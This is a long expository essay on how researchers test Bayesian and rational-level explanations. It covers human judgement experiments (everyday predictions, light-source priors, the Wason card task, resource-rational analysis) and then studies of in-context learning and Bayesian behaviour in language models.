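*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports that, in simulations with non-linear functions, a method could recover high-level variables only up to an arbitrary one-to-one relabelling of their values. For the counter, this would mean that a researcher could find the variable that holds its evidence but could not tell whether to read a stored 2 as a difference of two balls, odds of 5.4 to 1 or a probability of 0.84. This ambiguity seems harmless, because each reading gives the same predictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out a more troublesome ambiguity. An exact transformation guarantees that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but does not show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. Knowing that requires a further correspondence between variables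 and parts, like the one between B1 and the units h1 and h2.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation, without having to choose a single interpretation and state what it is. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. The method could show that two coding assistants decide when to stop in the same way, but not that either decides by concluding that the task is finished.

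Another problem is that researchers usually need to write down an algorithm before they can search for its variables, and then train the map on its answers. If those are the answers a system *should* give, the search may miss the ones it actually gives. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) let the investigator specify only which answers a variable can produce and how an intervention should change them, and take the expected answers from the system itself. On a benchmark for interpretability methods, this did about as well as the usual approach without needing correct answers. On natural science questions, the variable they found tracked the system's own answers, right or wrong, better than one trained on the correct answers.

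## Experiments that compare people with an ideal reasoner

Psychologists usually test explanations of human behaviour by comparing people's answers with those an ideal reasoner would give from the same information. They can't use interchange interventions, because nobody can copy a belief from one person's brain into another's. They calculate the ideal reasoner's answers with a rational analysis, most often using Bayes' rule. How much a close match shows depends on what the experimenters varied and where they got the ideal reasoner's prior.

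### Predictions from one number

In the much-discussed *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film will take in total if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a poem is if a friend reads you line 5 of it. The other topics were life spans, the running times of films, the reigns of pharaohs, the terms of members of the US House of Representatives, the baking times of cakes, time spent on hold and the length of marriages. Each student answered one question on each of five topics, with the amount "so far" assigned at random from five values. For most topics, the researchers could calculate the ideal answer from real data, such as the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems.

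The ideal reasoner assumes that people are equally likely to come across the film or poem at any point. If the total is T and the amount seen so far is t, the likelihood of t is therefore 1/T when T is at least t, and zero otherwise. For example, coming across line 10 is twice as probable if the poem has 20 lines as it is if the poem has 40. The best guess is the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to be above or below.

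Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The prior is then proportional to T^(−g) for some exponent g, and the best guess follows in four steps:

1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to T^(−g) × 1/T = T^(−(g+1)), for T ≥ t.
2. The area under this curve from t upwards is t^(−g)/g. Dividing by it gives the posterior g·t^g / T^(g+1).
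3. The probability that the total exceeds some value x is the area from x upwards, which is (t/x)^g.
4. Setting this equal to ½ gives x = 2^(1/g) × t.

The best guess is therefore a fixed multiple of the amount seen so far. For films the multiple is about 1.5, which corresponds to a g of about 1.7, so a film that has taken $40 million should end up with about $60 million. Using the same multiple for life spans would be absurd, since it would mean that a girl of 10 will die at 15 and a man of 75 at 112. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years, so the best guess for any young person is close to that mean. For the reigns of pharaohs, the best guess is the years reigned so far plus a constant, because of how the lengths of reigns are distributed.

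Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that the students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for life spans, film running times and takings, the lengths of poems, and terms in the House. The answers for cake baking times were also close, although those times follow no simple curve. The model had not been adjusted to fit any of these answers.

The remaining topics are weaker evidence. More than half of the students said that the marriage would last for ever, so the researchers dropped that question. Predictions for pharaohs' reigns were too high. The true distribution implies adding about 6.5 years to the reign so far. Another 35 students were asked how long a typical pharaoh ruled, and their median answer of 30 years implies adding about 12.4. The model fitted well with this mistaken prior. For time on hold, the true distribution was in dispute, so the researchers chose the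 prior that best fitted the students' predictions, a power law with g = 2.43. Because the prior was chosen this way, it may reflect what the students believed, but the fit is hardly a test of whether they reasoned well from those beliefs.

The researchers randomly assigned the value of t each student saw, so differences between the answers to different values are effects of t. This shows how predictions depend on the evidence. The study is less informative about the prior, because the researchers did not change it. Instead, they compared topics such as films, poems and pharaohs, which differ in many ways besides their distributions.

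### A crowd with few memories

Each median summarised the answers of about 25 to 40 students, and no student made more than one prediction about films. In 2008 the cognitive scientists Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadi Homaei showed that a crowd of simulated people could produce the same medians even if each remembered only two cases, drawn at random from the real distribution. When asked about a man of 50, a simulated person discarded any remembered life span below 50 and answered with the smallest one left. If none was left, the person guessed a fixed percentage above 50. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish acknowledge in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009) that this model, called MinK, matched the group data more precisely than the Bayesian one.

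The power law shows why such a crude method can do so well. Suppose both remembered cases exceed t. Each then has a probability of (t/x)^(g−1) of exceeding x, so the smaller of the two exceeds x with probability (t/x)^(2g−2). Under the ideal reasoner's posterior, the total exceeds x with probability (t/x)^g. When g is 2, these probabilities are equal, so the crowd's answers have the same distribution as the posterior. Choosing the smaller case favours low totals about as much as the likelihood 1/T does. But individuals' answers may be far from the ideal prediction. Someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 will predict very differently from someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89.

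The original data therefore did not show that individuals reason optimally. The crowd's knowledge of the distribution could come from its members' different memories, in which case the explanation "she predicted $60 million because she combined what she knew about films with the takings so far" might be false of every student.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish set out to separate the two models. (Griffiths was also an author of the original study.) They asked 35 people for 20 predictions about each of eight topics. After the first question on a topic, the computer chose each new t at random between zero and the person's previous answer. This turns a small difference between the models into a large one:

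- *MinK gets stuck.* Sooner or later t falls below the smaller of the two remembered cases. The person answers with that case, the next t is lower still, and the answer never changes again.
- *A Bayesian's answers come to follow the prior.* Suppose a person draws each answer at random from the posterior, and that the answers already follow the prior. Choosing t at random below a total, as the computer does, and then drawing a new total from the posterior for that t leaves the distribution of totals as it was. Under mild conditions, the answers approach this distribution from any starting point.

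After ten predictions, at least 94% of simulated MinK runs were stuck for every topic except film takings, where 77% were. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared people's last ten answers with each model for the six topics they analysed. The Bayesian model was clearly closer for film takings, pharaohs, running times and cakes, while MinK was slightly closer for poems and life spans.

This is good evidence against the idea that people rely on the same two cases every time. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they recall a few new cases for each question, because their answers would then keep changing. The successful Bayesian model also differs from the ideal reasoner in the 2006 study, which gave the median of the posterior, the best single guess. The successful model drew an answer at random from the posterior, which is a worse guess on average. So the experiment supports the claim that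 individuals know a good deal about everyday distributions, but not that they make the best possible use of what they know.

### Moving the light

Another way to test whether a prior causes people's judgements is to change it. A shaded disc that is bright at the top usually looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent, because people assume that light comes from above. In Adams, Graf and Ernst's *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004), people first judged discs shaded at many angles, which revealed the direction each person assumed the light came from. During training they could also touch the discs, whose felt shapes were consistent with a light 30° to one side of that direction. Afterwards they judged discs by sight alone again, and the assumed direction had moved slightly towards the trained one.

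Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, describe a later version in more detail. People looked at virtual discs with one eye and felt them through a device that pushed back against a finger. Before training, each person made 192 judgements, eight for each of 24 angles. A Bayesian model fitted them well, with an average r² of 0.92. In this model, the odds that a disc is a bump are:

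odds of a bump = prior odds of a bump × (probability that light comes from the bright side ÷ probability that it comes from the dark side)

The model predicts which judgements will change when the prior about light changes. If someone assumes that light comes from straight above and has no preference for bumps or dents, a disc whose brightest edge is 100° clockwise from the top should usually look like a dent to them, because that edge is nearer the bottom than the top. If the assumed light direction shifts 30° clockwise, the edge is only 70° away from it, so the disc should usually look like a bump. A disc that is brightest at the very top should look like a bump in both cases.

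While people could touch the discs, their answers shifted by an average of 29.97°, almost exactly matching the trained direction, but this proves little because they could feel the right answer. In the first test by sight alone, the answers of the eleven people in this group also differed significantly from their starting point, and a shift was still detectable days later. In a related experiment, reported in Kerrigan and Adams's *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* (2013), people learned over a few hours that red light came roughly from overhead and green light from a direction shifted by 10°.

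The training counts as an intervention on the prior only if it didn't also change the answers by some other route. Mere practice or tiredness can't explain the result, because the experimenters shifted the light clockwise for some people and anticlockwise for others. A more serious possibility is that people learned a habit of answering "bump" to discs at certain angles, without any change in where they assumed the light was.

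The 2004 experiment addressed this by testing people on an unpractised task, judging how light or dark a surface was in a picture resembling a folded card. These judgements also depend on where the light comes from, because if two surfaces look equally bright, the one facing the light must be made of darker material than the one in shadow. Adams and colleagues found that training with the discs changed these judgements too. A changed assumption about light would have that effect, unlike a habit of calling certain discs bumps.

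This is why the lighting experiment supports a causal claim more strongly than a good fit does. Before training, a fixed rule linking shading angles to answers could have fitted the judgements as well as a calculation with a prior, just as the counter and the calculator agreed about the urns while the odds were even. But the two explanations predict different judgements when the prior changes. For this reason, Rescorla relied on the experiment in his defence of Bayesian models.

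The transfer had limits. Champion and Adams (2007) found in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* that training changed the assumed light when people judged shapes but not when they searched for an odd shape among others. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (2021) argues that people use the assumption in separate processes when they judge shape and when they judge lightness. The trained shift also survived days of ordinary overhead light, and Adams and colleagues infer that people had tied it to the laboratory. Seriès and Seitz, in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, distinguish expectations that apply everywhere from those tied to a context. The explanation "He saw a bump because he assumed that the light came from the right" may therefore be true of a person in one task but not in another.

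An effect that disappears when the feedback stops would need a different explanation. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* reports an experiment on how people judge slant, in which touch strongly but temporarily altered what people saw. The researchers concluded that people had probably given more weight to touch while it was available, without changing their prior.

Experimenters can also leave the prior alone and change the evidence about the light. According to *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, when a real lamp hung above pictures of bumps and dents, all of the answers fitted light from above. With the lamp below, only 48% did. This was mainly because people differed, with six of the 14 participants answering in line with the lamp's position, rather than because everyone half trusted the lamp. As with the predictions about films, the group average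 can misdescribe individuals.

The ideal reasoner was a poorer guide to how people learned the new prior. In the 2010 study, a second group could touch the discs and also saw them in depth with both eyes from the start of each training trial. They learned significantly less than people who had touch alone, even though they had more information about the true shapes. When people saw the depth only now and then, after they had formed an impression of the shape, they learned about as much as with touch alone. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf conclude that people adjust the prior mainly when they have to correct a mistaken perception. A rational-level explanation can thus account for what someone sees, given the prior, without explaining how experience changes the prior.

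### Redescribing the goal

Wason and Shapiro's four cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and only the A and the 3 could break the rule that an A has an even number on the other side. In many versions of the task, people hardly ever choose the 3, and those who turn a second card usually choose the 2. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater argued that this choice is sensible if people have a different goal from the one the experimenter intended. Perhaps they treat the cards as a sample and want to learn whether the rule holds in general or whether letters and numbers are unrelated. The best card is then the one they can expect to reduce their uncertainty most.

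If you suspect that a rare mushroom causes a rash, it makes sense to ask people who ate it whether they have a rash, and people with a rash whether they ate it. Asking people without a rash, who correspond to the 3, is nearly useless, because almost all of them will say they never ate the mushroom, whether or not your suspicion is right.

A simplified version of Oaksford and Chater's calculation quantifies this. It compares two hypotheses that start out equally probable. One is that the rule holds, so every A has an even number behind it. The other is that letters and numbers are unrelated, so even numbers turn up behind the A at the same rate as behind the other letters. The rate behind the other letters is fixed and is the same under both hypotheses. The table gives the expected reduction in uncertainty from turning each card, measured in bits. One *bit* is the uncertainty of a fair coin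 toss, which is also the uncertainty at the start.

| Card | A and even numbers both 1 in 10 | Both 1 in 2 | A 1 in 26, even numbers 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both features are rare, the cards rank A, 2, 3, B in usefulness, which is also their order of popularity, so the apparent error becomes the best choice. But when both features are common, the 3 is as useful as the A, and the 2 is nearly worthless. The 3 is also more useful than the 2 in the last column, which uses the frequencies expected from picking letters and whole numbers at random. Oaksford and Chater's account therefore works only if people treat the features as rare even when they are not. They argued that people do so by habit, because most properties in everyday rules are rare.

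A theorist who is free enough to redescribe people's goals could make almost any behaviour rational. The account becomes testable when it predicts how choices would change. Sehon also requires such predictions before we attribute a goal to someone. In this case, the account predicts that people will choose the 3 more often, and the 2 less often, once they learn that the features are common. If they learned this and chose as before, that would count against the account.

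The results of such tests are mixed. Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues reported in 1997 that choices in a related task varied with the frequencies roughly as predicted. Two years later, Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reported an experiment in which experience with the cards changed people's estimates of the frequencies but not their choices. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose cards by their expected information, although they might still follow a fixed habit that suits a world where most features are rare. Rarity would then help explain how people came to have the habit, but it would not be a reason they acted on in the experiment.

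### The dispute over Bayesian models

By 2011 psychologists had built Bayesian models of learning, language, vision, memory and much else. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that much of this work tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compared it with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside, and with evolutionary psychology, which also used assumptions about optimality. They argued that Bayes' rule is trivial and that the important assumptions concern which hypotheses people consider and how the model approximates the calculation. In their view, modellers often did not say which of these assumptions were claims about the mind, seldom measured the environment, seldom compared several Bayesian models of the same task, and often restated existing mechanistic theories.

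A year later the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories". They complained that modellers could choose priors, likelihoods and loss functions after seeing the data, and that simpler, non-Bayesian models often fitted equally well.

Predictions about time on hold show how much freedom this can give. With the fitted power law, the best guess is about 1.33 times the time already spent waiting, assuming that guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high. If guessing too low is instead three times as bad, the best guess is the value that the total has only a ¼ chance of exceeding. After a wait of t, the chance that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^g. Setting this equal to ¼ gives x = 4^(1/g) × t, which is again 1.33t if g is 4.86 instead of 2.43. The first model describes people who expect some very long waits and mind both errors equally. The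 second describes people who expect long waits to be much rarer but hate to underestimate them. Both models give the same answer for every t, so no collection of best guesses could distinguish them. Asking people how long such waits usually last, or paying them differently for the two kinds of error, might do so.

The objections apply to some studies more than others. For films and poems, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the prior from public records and adjusted nothing. For pharaohs, they asked other students. Seriès and Seitz describe another case, in which researchers used people's errors to infer which line orientations people expected. These expectations matched the orientations measured in a collection of photographs, with horizontal and vertical lines the most common in both. However, MinK is the kind of rival that Bowers and Davis had in mind, and taking the prior from public records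 did not rule it out.

Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that most modellers use the Bayesian framework to generate testable hypotheses, which does not commit them to saying that people are optimal or that any particular process takes place in people's heads. They accepted that a few studies, such as the one on everyday predictions, do argue for optimality, and agreed with their critics that such an argument needs strong constraints on the model's assumptions.

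This reply answers the charge that Bayesian modellers believe in a perfectly rational mind, but it also limits what a good fit can explain. If modellers make no claim about processes, a good fit does not show that a student predicted $60 million *by* weighing a prior against the evidence. That leaves a causal claim about how predictions depend on the evidence and on what people expect beforehand. Interventionists would accept this claim as an explanation if it holds up when someone changes those expectations, as Adams and her colleagues did. Jones and Love, however, held that Bayesian models can offer substantive explanations only if modellers develop them together with accounts of the representations and procedures people use.

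### When thinking has a cost

*Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out at length in 2020, partly meets that demand. Lieder and Griffiths make computational limits central, whereas Anderson had assumed as little as possible about them. The theorist lists procedures that a mind could carry out, estimates the time or effort each would take, and works out which gives the best results after deducting for that time or effort. The ideal is therefore a procedure, and it may sometimes give wrong answers.

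A rough procedure can be the best one in the urn task. After three red balls and one black, the probability of urn A is about 0.84, so someone who always names the likelier urn will be right 84% of the time. Suppose a person cannot calculate this probability but can sample from it by imagining an urn, with each urn coming to mind as often as its posterior probability. Someone who answers from one sample will be right with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 74%. Using the majority of three samples raises this to 80%. If each sample takes as long as stating the answer, a person using one sample can make twice as many guesses in an hour as a person using three, and will get far more right. If samples take almost no time, three are better. In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that people may often do best by deciding from very few samples.

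The two sides of the argument about everyday predictions are closer than they first appeared. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei's simulated people relied on two remembered cases, and the model that Lewandowsky and his colleagues favoured draws a single answer from the posterior. Someone with a large store of experience who recalls a case or two afresh for each question would not be an ideal reasoner, but would be using a procedure that takes little effort and reflects the true distribution.

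The approach also yields predictions that experimenters can test by intervening. When people estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting number, they usually adjust too little. If each adjustment takes time, stopping early can be sensible, and people should stop earlier when the penalty for taking time is higher and later when the penalty for error is higher. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues varied both penalties and found that the bias towards the starting number changed in the predicted directions.

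However, this only partly settles the matter, because a theorist who may choose both the list of procedures and the time and effort each one takes has new ways to fit the data after the fact. Bowers and Davis's complaint applies to these choices as much as to priors, and researchers can respond in the same way, by measuring the time and effort separately or by changing them. Researchers also cannot use optimality to decide between two procedures that take similar time and effort and give similar answers. For that, they need evidence about the steps themselves, such as how long people take or how much one person's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

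## Experiments that predict language models without looking inside

A rational analysis begins by specifying the system's goal. This is easier for language models than for people, because engineers choose a model's training objective, whereas Oaksford and Chater had to guess what people were trying to find out from the cards. Ku and colleagues describe an analysis by R. Thomas McCoy and others that starts from the objective of predicting the next piece of text. A good predictor of text relies on how common each continuation is, so a language model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought to make no difference.

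GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, behaved as predicted. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words. Citing what the model should have concluded from the list cannot explain the gap in counting accuracy, because a list of 29 letters supports the answer 29 as well as a list of 30 supports the answer 30. The training objective can explain both results, though that explanation is a claim about the model's history.

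Griffiths and others have also used the model of everyday predictions to infer GPT-4's priors about how long things last. As with time on hold, fitting a prior to the answers is hardly a test. A better test would be to retrain the language model on different text and see whether its answers change as predicted. This is impractical for outsiders to do with a model like GPT-4, but easy with a small network.

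### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained many small networks from scratch to study *in-context learning*, a language model's change of behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. The networks were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each learned one of three kinds of task:

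- *Balls and urns.* The network sees balls drawn one at a time from an urn and predicts the next one. There are 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, and each urn has its own mixture.
- *Linear regression.* The network sees lists of numbers, each paired with a weighted sum of its entries plus some noise. It then predicts the sum for a new list. Each task has its own weights.
- *Classification.* The network sees distorted versions of several items, each labelled 0 or 1. It then has to label another distorted version of one of them.

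The researchers drew between 4 and 4,096 tasks at random from an unlimited range and trained each network only on those. Each task was defined by an urn, a set of weights or a set of labelled items. They then compared each network's predictions with those of two ideal reasoners: a *memorising predictor*, whose prior covers only the tasks used in training, and a *generalising predictor*, whose prior covers the whole range they came from.

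Suppose that training used only the two urns from the earlier example, with 70% and 30% red balls. After three reds and a black, the memorising predictor gives the 70% urn a probability of 0.84, so its probability of another red is 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.64. The generalising predictor starts by treating every proportion of red as equally likely. Its probability of another red is the number of reds plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two, which is 4/6, or about 0.67. These predictions are close, but they would differ greatly for a new urn containing only red balls. After 20 reds, the memorising predictor gives the 70% urn a probability of almost 1, so its probability of another red is only 0.70, while the generalising predictor's is 21/22, or about 0.95.

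In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks came to behave like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many tasks like the generalising one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, a network first resembled the generalising predictor and, after more training, the memorising one. This order is puzzling because the memorising predictor nearly always does better on the training tasks, so training that simply rewarded good predictions would seem to favour it from the start.

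### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the order by applying Bayes' rule a second time, with the two predictors in place of the urns and the training data in place of the balls. Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition, and two assumptions about neural networks then fill in the terms:

- *Networks learn less and less from each further step of training.* An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to the number of steps, N. A network's evidence grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1.
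- *Networks favour simple solutions.* The more complex a predictor is, the lower its prior. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed each predictor's program, together with any data it needs, and measured the size of the result. The memorising predictor has to store all the training tasks, so it usually becomes more complex as their number grows.

The resulting log-odds in favour of memorising are:

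η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − P

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's average advantage in fit on the training tasks, γ is a scale factor, and P is the penalty for the memorising predictor's extra complexity. The exponent β sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity. The network's predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one.

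The table uses invented numbers: α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and P = 10.

| Training steps | Advantage in fit | η | Odds | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | −5 | about 148 to 1 for generalising | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 0 | even | 50% |
| 40,000 | 200 × 0.1 = 20 | 10 | about 22,000 to 1 for memorising | over 99.99% |

Early in training, the penalty on complexity outweighs the memorising predictor's better fit, so the simpler, generalising predictor prevails. The advantage in fit keeps growing while the penalty stays the same, so memorising eventually replaces generalising.

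The researchers fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs, separately for each of 72 maps. A map covers one network size, prompt length and number of dimensions, and contains 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They used 80% of the points on each map for fitting and held back the rest. Averaged over the maps, the match with the networks' outputs was:

- 0.97 for linear regression, measured by R², the share of variation that the model accounts for;
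- 0.92 for classification, measured by agreement between the predicted and actual answers;
- 0.97 for balls and urns, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values.

These fits are very good for a formula with three parameters. However, the held-back points came from the same maps as the fitted points, so they mostly tested whether the formula could fill gaps between conditions it had already been fitted to.

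The formula's new predictions are a harder test. Setting η to zero gives the step at which memorising overtakes generalising:

N* = (P / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

With the invented numbers this is (10/0.1)², or 10,000 steps. If extra tasks doubled the penalty, the crossover would move to 40,000 steps. If they also halved the advantage in fit, it would move to 160,000. The crossover time should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. To check this for 256 and 512 urns, the researchers trained networks for 2 million and 10 million steps. The crossover times did grow faster, though the last two came later than predicted. The researchers also confirmed that behaviour changes fastest near the crossover, and that the shift towards memorising follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α).

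Allan Raventós and colleagues had concluded that, above some number of tasks, a network only gets closer to the generalising predictor, however long it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues found instead that such networks were approaching both predictors, the memorising one faster than the generalising one.

### What was changed and what was fitted

The experimenters varied the number of tasks, the length of training and the size of the network while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, so the study supports causal claims about all three. For example, training a network on more urns makes it behave more like the generalising predictor, and widening its layers makes it memorise more.

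Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "posterior" from the training conditions and the fitted parameters. Nobody changed it or found it inside a network. They report that it correlates at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks' behaviour was to each predictor, but this shows only that the formula describes the behaviour. Because the fitted β was lower for larger networks, they also suggest that these networks penalise complexity less. They did change the networks' size, but the weaker penalty is an interpretation of the lower β.

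This posterior depends only on how the network was trained, so the formula gives it the same value whatever balls come out of the urn. It therefore also isn't a belief that a network might form while reading its prompt. The probability of each urn should change from prompt to prompt, but it belongs to the calculation *within* each predictor. A network can match the results of those calculations without carrying them out, just as a crowd of simulated people with two memories each matched Bayesian predictions. For example, a network that counted the balls of each type, added one to each count and divided would match the generalising predictor for urns perfectly without considering any urns, so it would resemble the counter more than the calculator.

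The study is therefore strong evidence about how training made networks behave *as if* they weighed two hypotheses. For that purpose, leaving out the mechanism may even be an advantage. Other researchers had attributed the switch from generalising to memorising to the decline of *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier match in the prompt and copy what came after it. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same switch in the urn task, where their one-layer networks never develop induction heads. The decline of induction heads can't explain that result, but an explanation that cites fit and complexity covers both cases.

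Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. Two predictors were enough for these tasks, but an earlier study of a slightly richer task needed four. They tested the formula only on inputs like those seen in training, although the two predictors differ most on unfamiliar inputs, such as the all-red urn. The formula does not apply to the very start of training, before a network resembles either predictor. With a constant learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, some networks also did not fully memorise, contrary to the theory.

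The measure of complexity was the weakest part. In three of the classification conditions, the two compressed programs were about the same size, yet the networks clearly favoured memorising when there were few items. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those conditions, which made the fit good. Bowers and Davis objected to this kind of post hoc adjustment, although here it affected only three of the 72 maps.

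### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Some earlier researchers called the generalising predictor "non-Bayesian" because it isn't the best response to the tasks used in training. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They tentatively conclude that it is approximately Bayesian if networks prefer simple solutions and learn less from each further training step. A critic could answer that almost any behaviour would count as Bayesian given enough freedom to choose the assumptions.

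Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had avoided this problem by testing the *martingale property*, which a Bayesian learner must have whatever its prior, provided it treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Suppose a language model has seen 50 draws from an urn and gives the next ball a 60% chance of being red. It then makes up a draw according to its own prediction, adds it to the prompt, predicts again, and so on. Its prediction may rise or fall in any one run, but the average over many runs should stay at 60%, because the model has learned nothing about the urn from draws it made up.

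Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on simulated coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve and short descriptions of patients. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but violations became more common when they generated 100. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian, but noted that the data sets were small and artificial.

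Failing on long runs is weaker evidence against Bayesian prediction than failing on short ones. Falck and colleagues point out that a model that departs from Bayesian prediction with a small probability p at each step will do so at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, this is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. They therefore kept most of their runs short.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they started the sequence with five answers the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale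 property. The result therefore shows that the violation they measured was temporary, but not that the model had become Bayesian.

Other researchers asked how much such violations matter. An exact Bayesian predictor gives the same answer whatever the order of the coin tosses in its prompt, and language models usually do not. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but they measured how much worse the models' predictions were as a result. After 256 examples of a two-valued sequence, the predictions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese language model, cost only 0.020 bits more than the ideal ones in its 7-billion-weight version and 0.011 in its 14-billion-weight version. (These figures are for predictions slightly adjusted so that no symbol had a probability near zero.)

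With so many examples, almost any sensible method gives the same predictions. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a non-Bayesian rule that predicts each symbol as often as it has appeared so far. With four possible symbols and only four examples, the smaller model's predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the rule's. By 256 examples, the difference was 0.001 bits. Small samples are more informative because only the Bayesian method allows for symbols that have not appeared yet.

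Tests of this kind cannot distinguish a model that uses Bayes' rule from one that adds a little to every count. Researchers can instead try to change the prior, as in the lighting experiments. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models how a coin was biased and also showed them tosses. The tosses outweighed the instructions. The models updated in a broadly Bayesian way, and most of their errors came from badly calibrated priors. So an explanation such as "it predicted heads because you told it that the coin was biased" may be wrong when the prompt also contains many tosses, even if the instruction gave the model a good reason to predict heads.

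Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, reports that small transformers came within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact Bayesian posterior on problems where memorising was impossible, while simpler networks of the same capacity failed badly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that such a match does not make training a Bayesian process.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on whether a model can reason at length or run code before responding. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal tested models on tasks that included using experimental results to identify fictional proteins, which the models could not have read about. Models that answered directly generally violated Bayes' rule, while those that first reasoned at length computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations.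 When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

Calling a language model Bayesian or non-Bayesian would therefore be misleading without saying how it is being used. When a model writes and runs a program that multiplies a prior by likelihoods, that program is a calculator in the earlier sense, and anyone can inspect it. The program is good evidence that the answer came from Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that the network would use the same rule if it had to answer immediately.

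### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

These experiments concern probabilities, whereas everyday explanations by reasons cite beliefs and desires. Many researchers look for such states inside language models. They usually train a probe to find a pattern of activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and then ask whether the pattern does what a belief should do. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that this approach is too fragile and that researchers should first study how models behave across many contexts.

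Friedman and Duede's main argument relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide behaviour, can be about many subjects, and have to fit with other states of the same kind. A probe could therefore find a pattern that meets the usual criteria for belief when the model only accepts the statement. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is practically at stake.

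Suppose a coding assistant stops when its tests pass. It may believe that the task is finished, or it may only accept this because of instructions to be quick. To find out, an investigator could change the instructions and keep the test report the same, or do the reverse. Friedman and Duede call for *severe* tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Changing the signal is a severe test of whether the two urn devices use a prior, whereas giving them the same draws at even odds is not, because the counter passes that test.

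Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and others as an example of their approach. The researchers asked language models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then observed their choices, for instance whether they picked disposable or reusable cutlery. The models' stated views and choices often shifted after they debated the question or read about it. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful for deciding when to trust a model, whether or not the model has beliefs.

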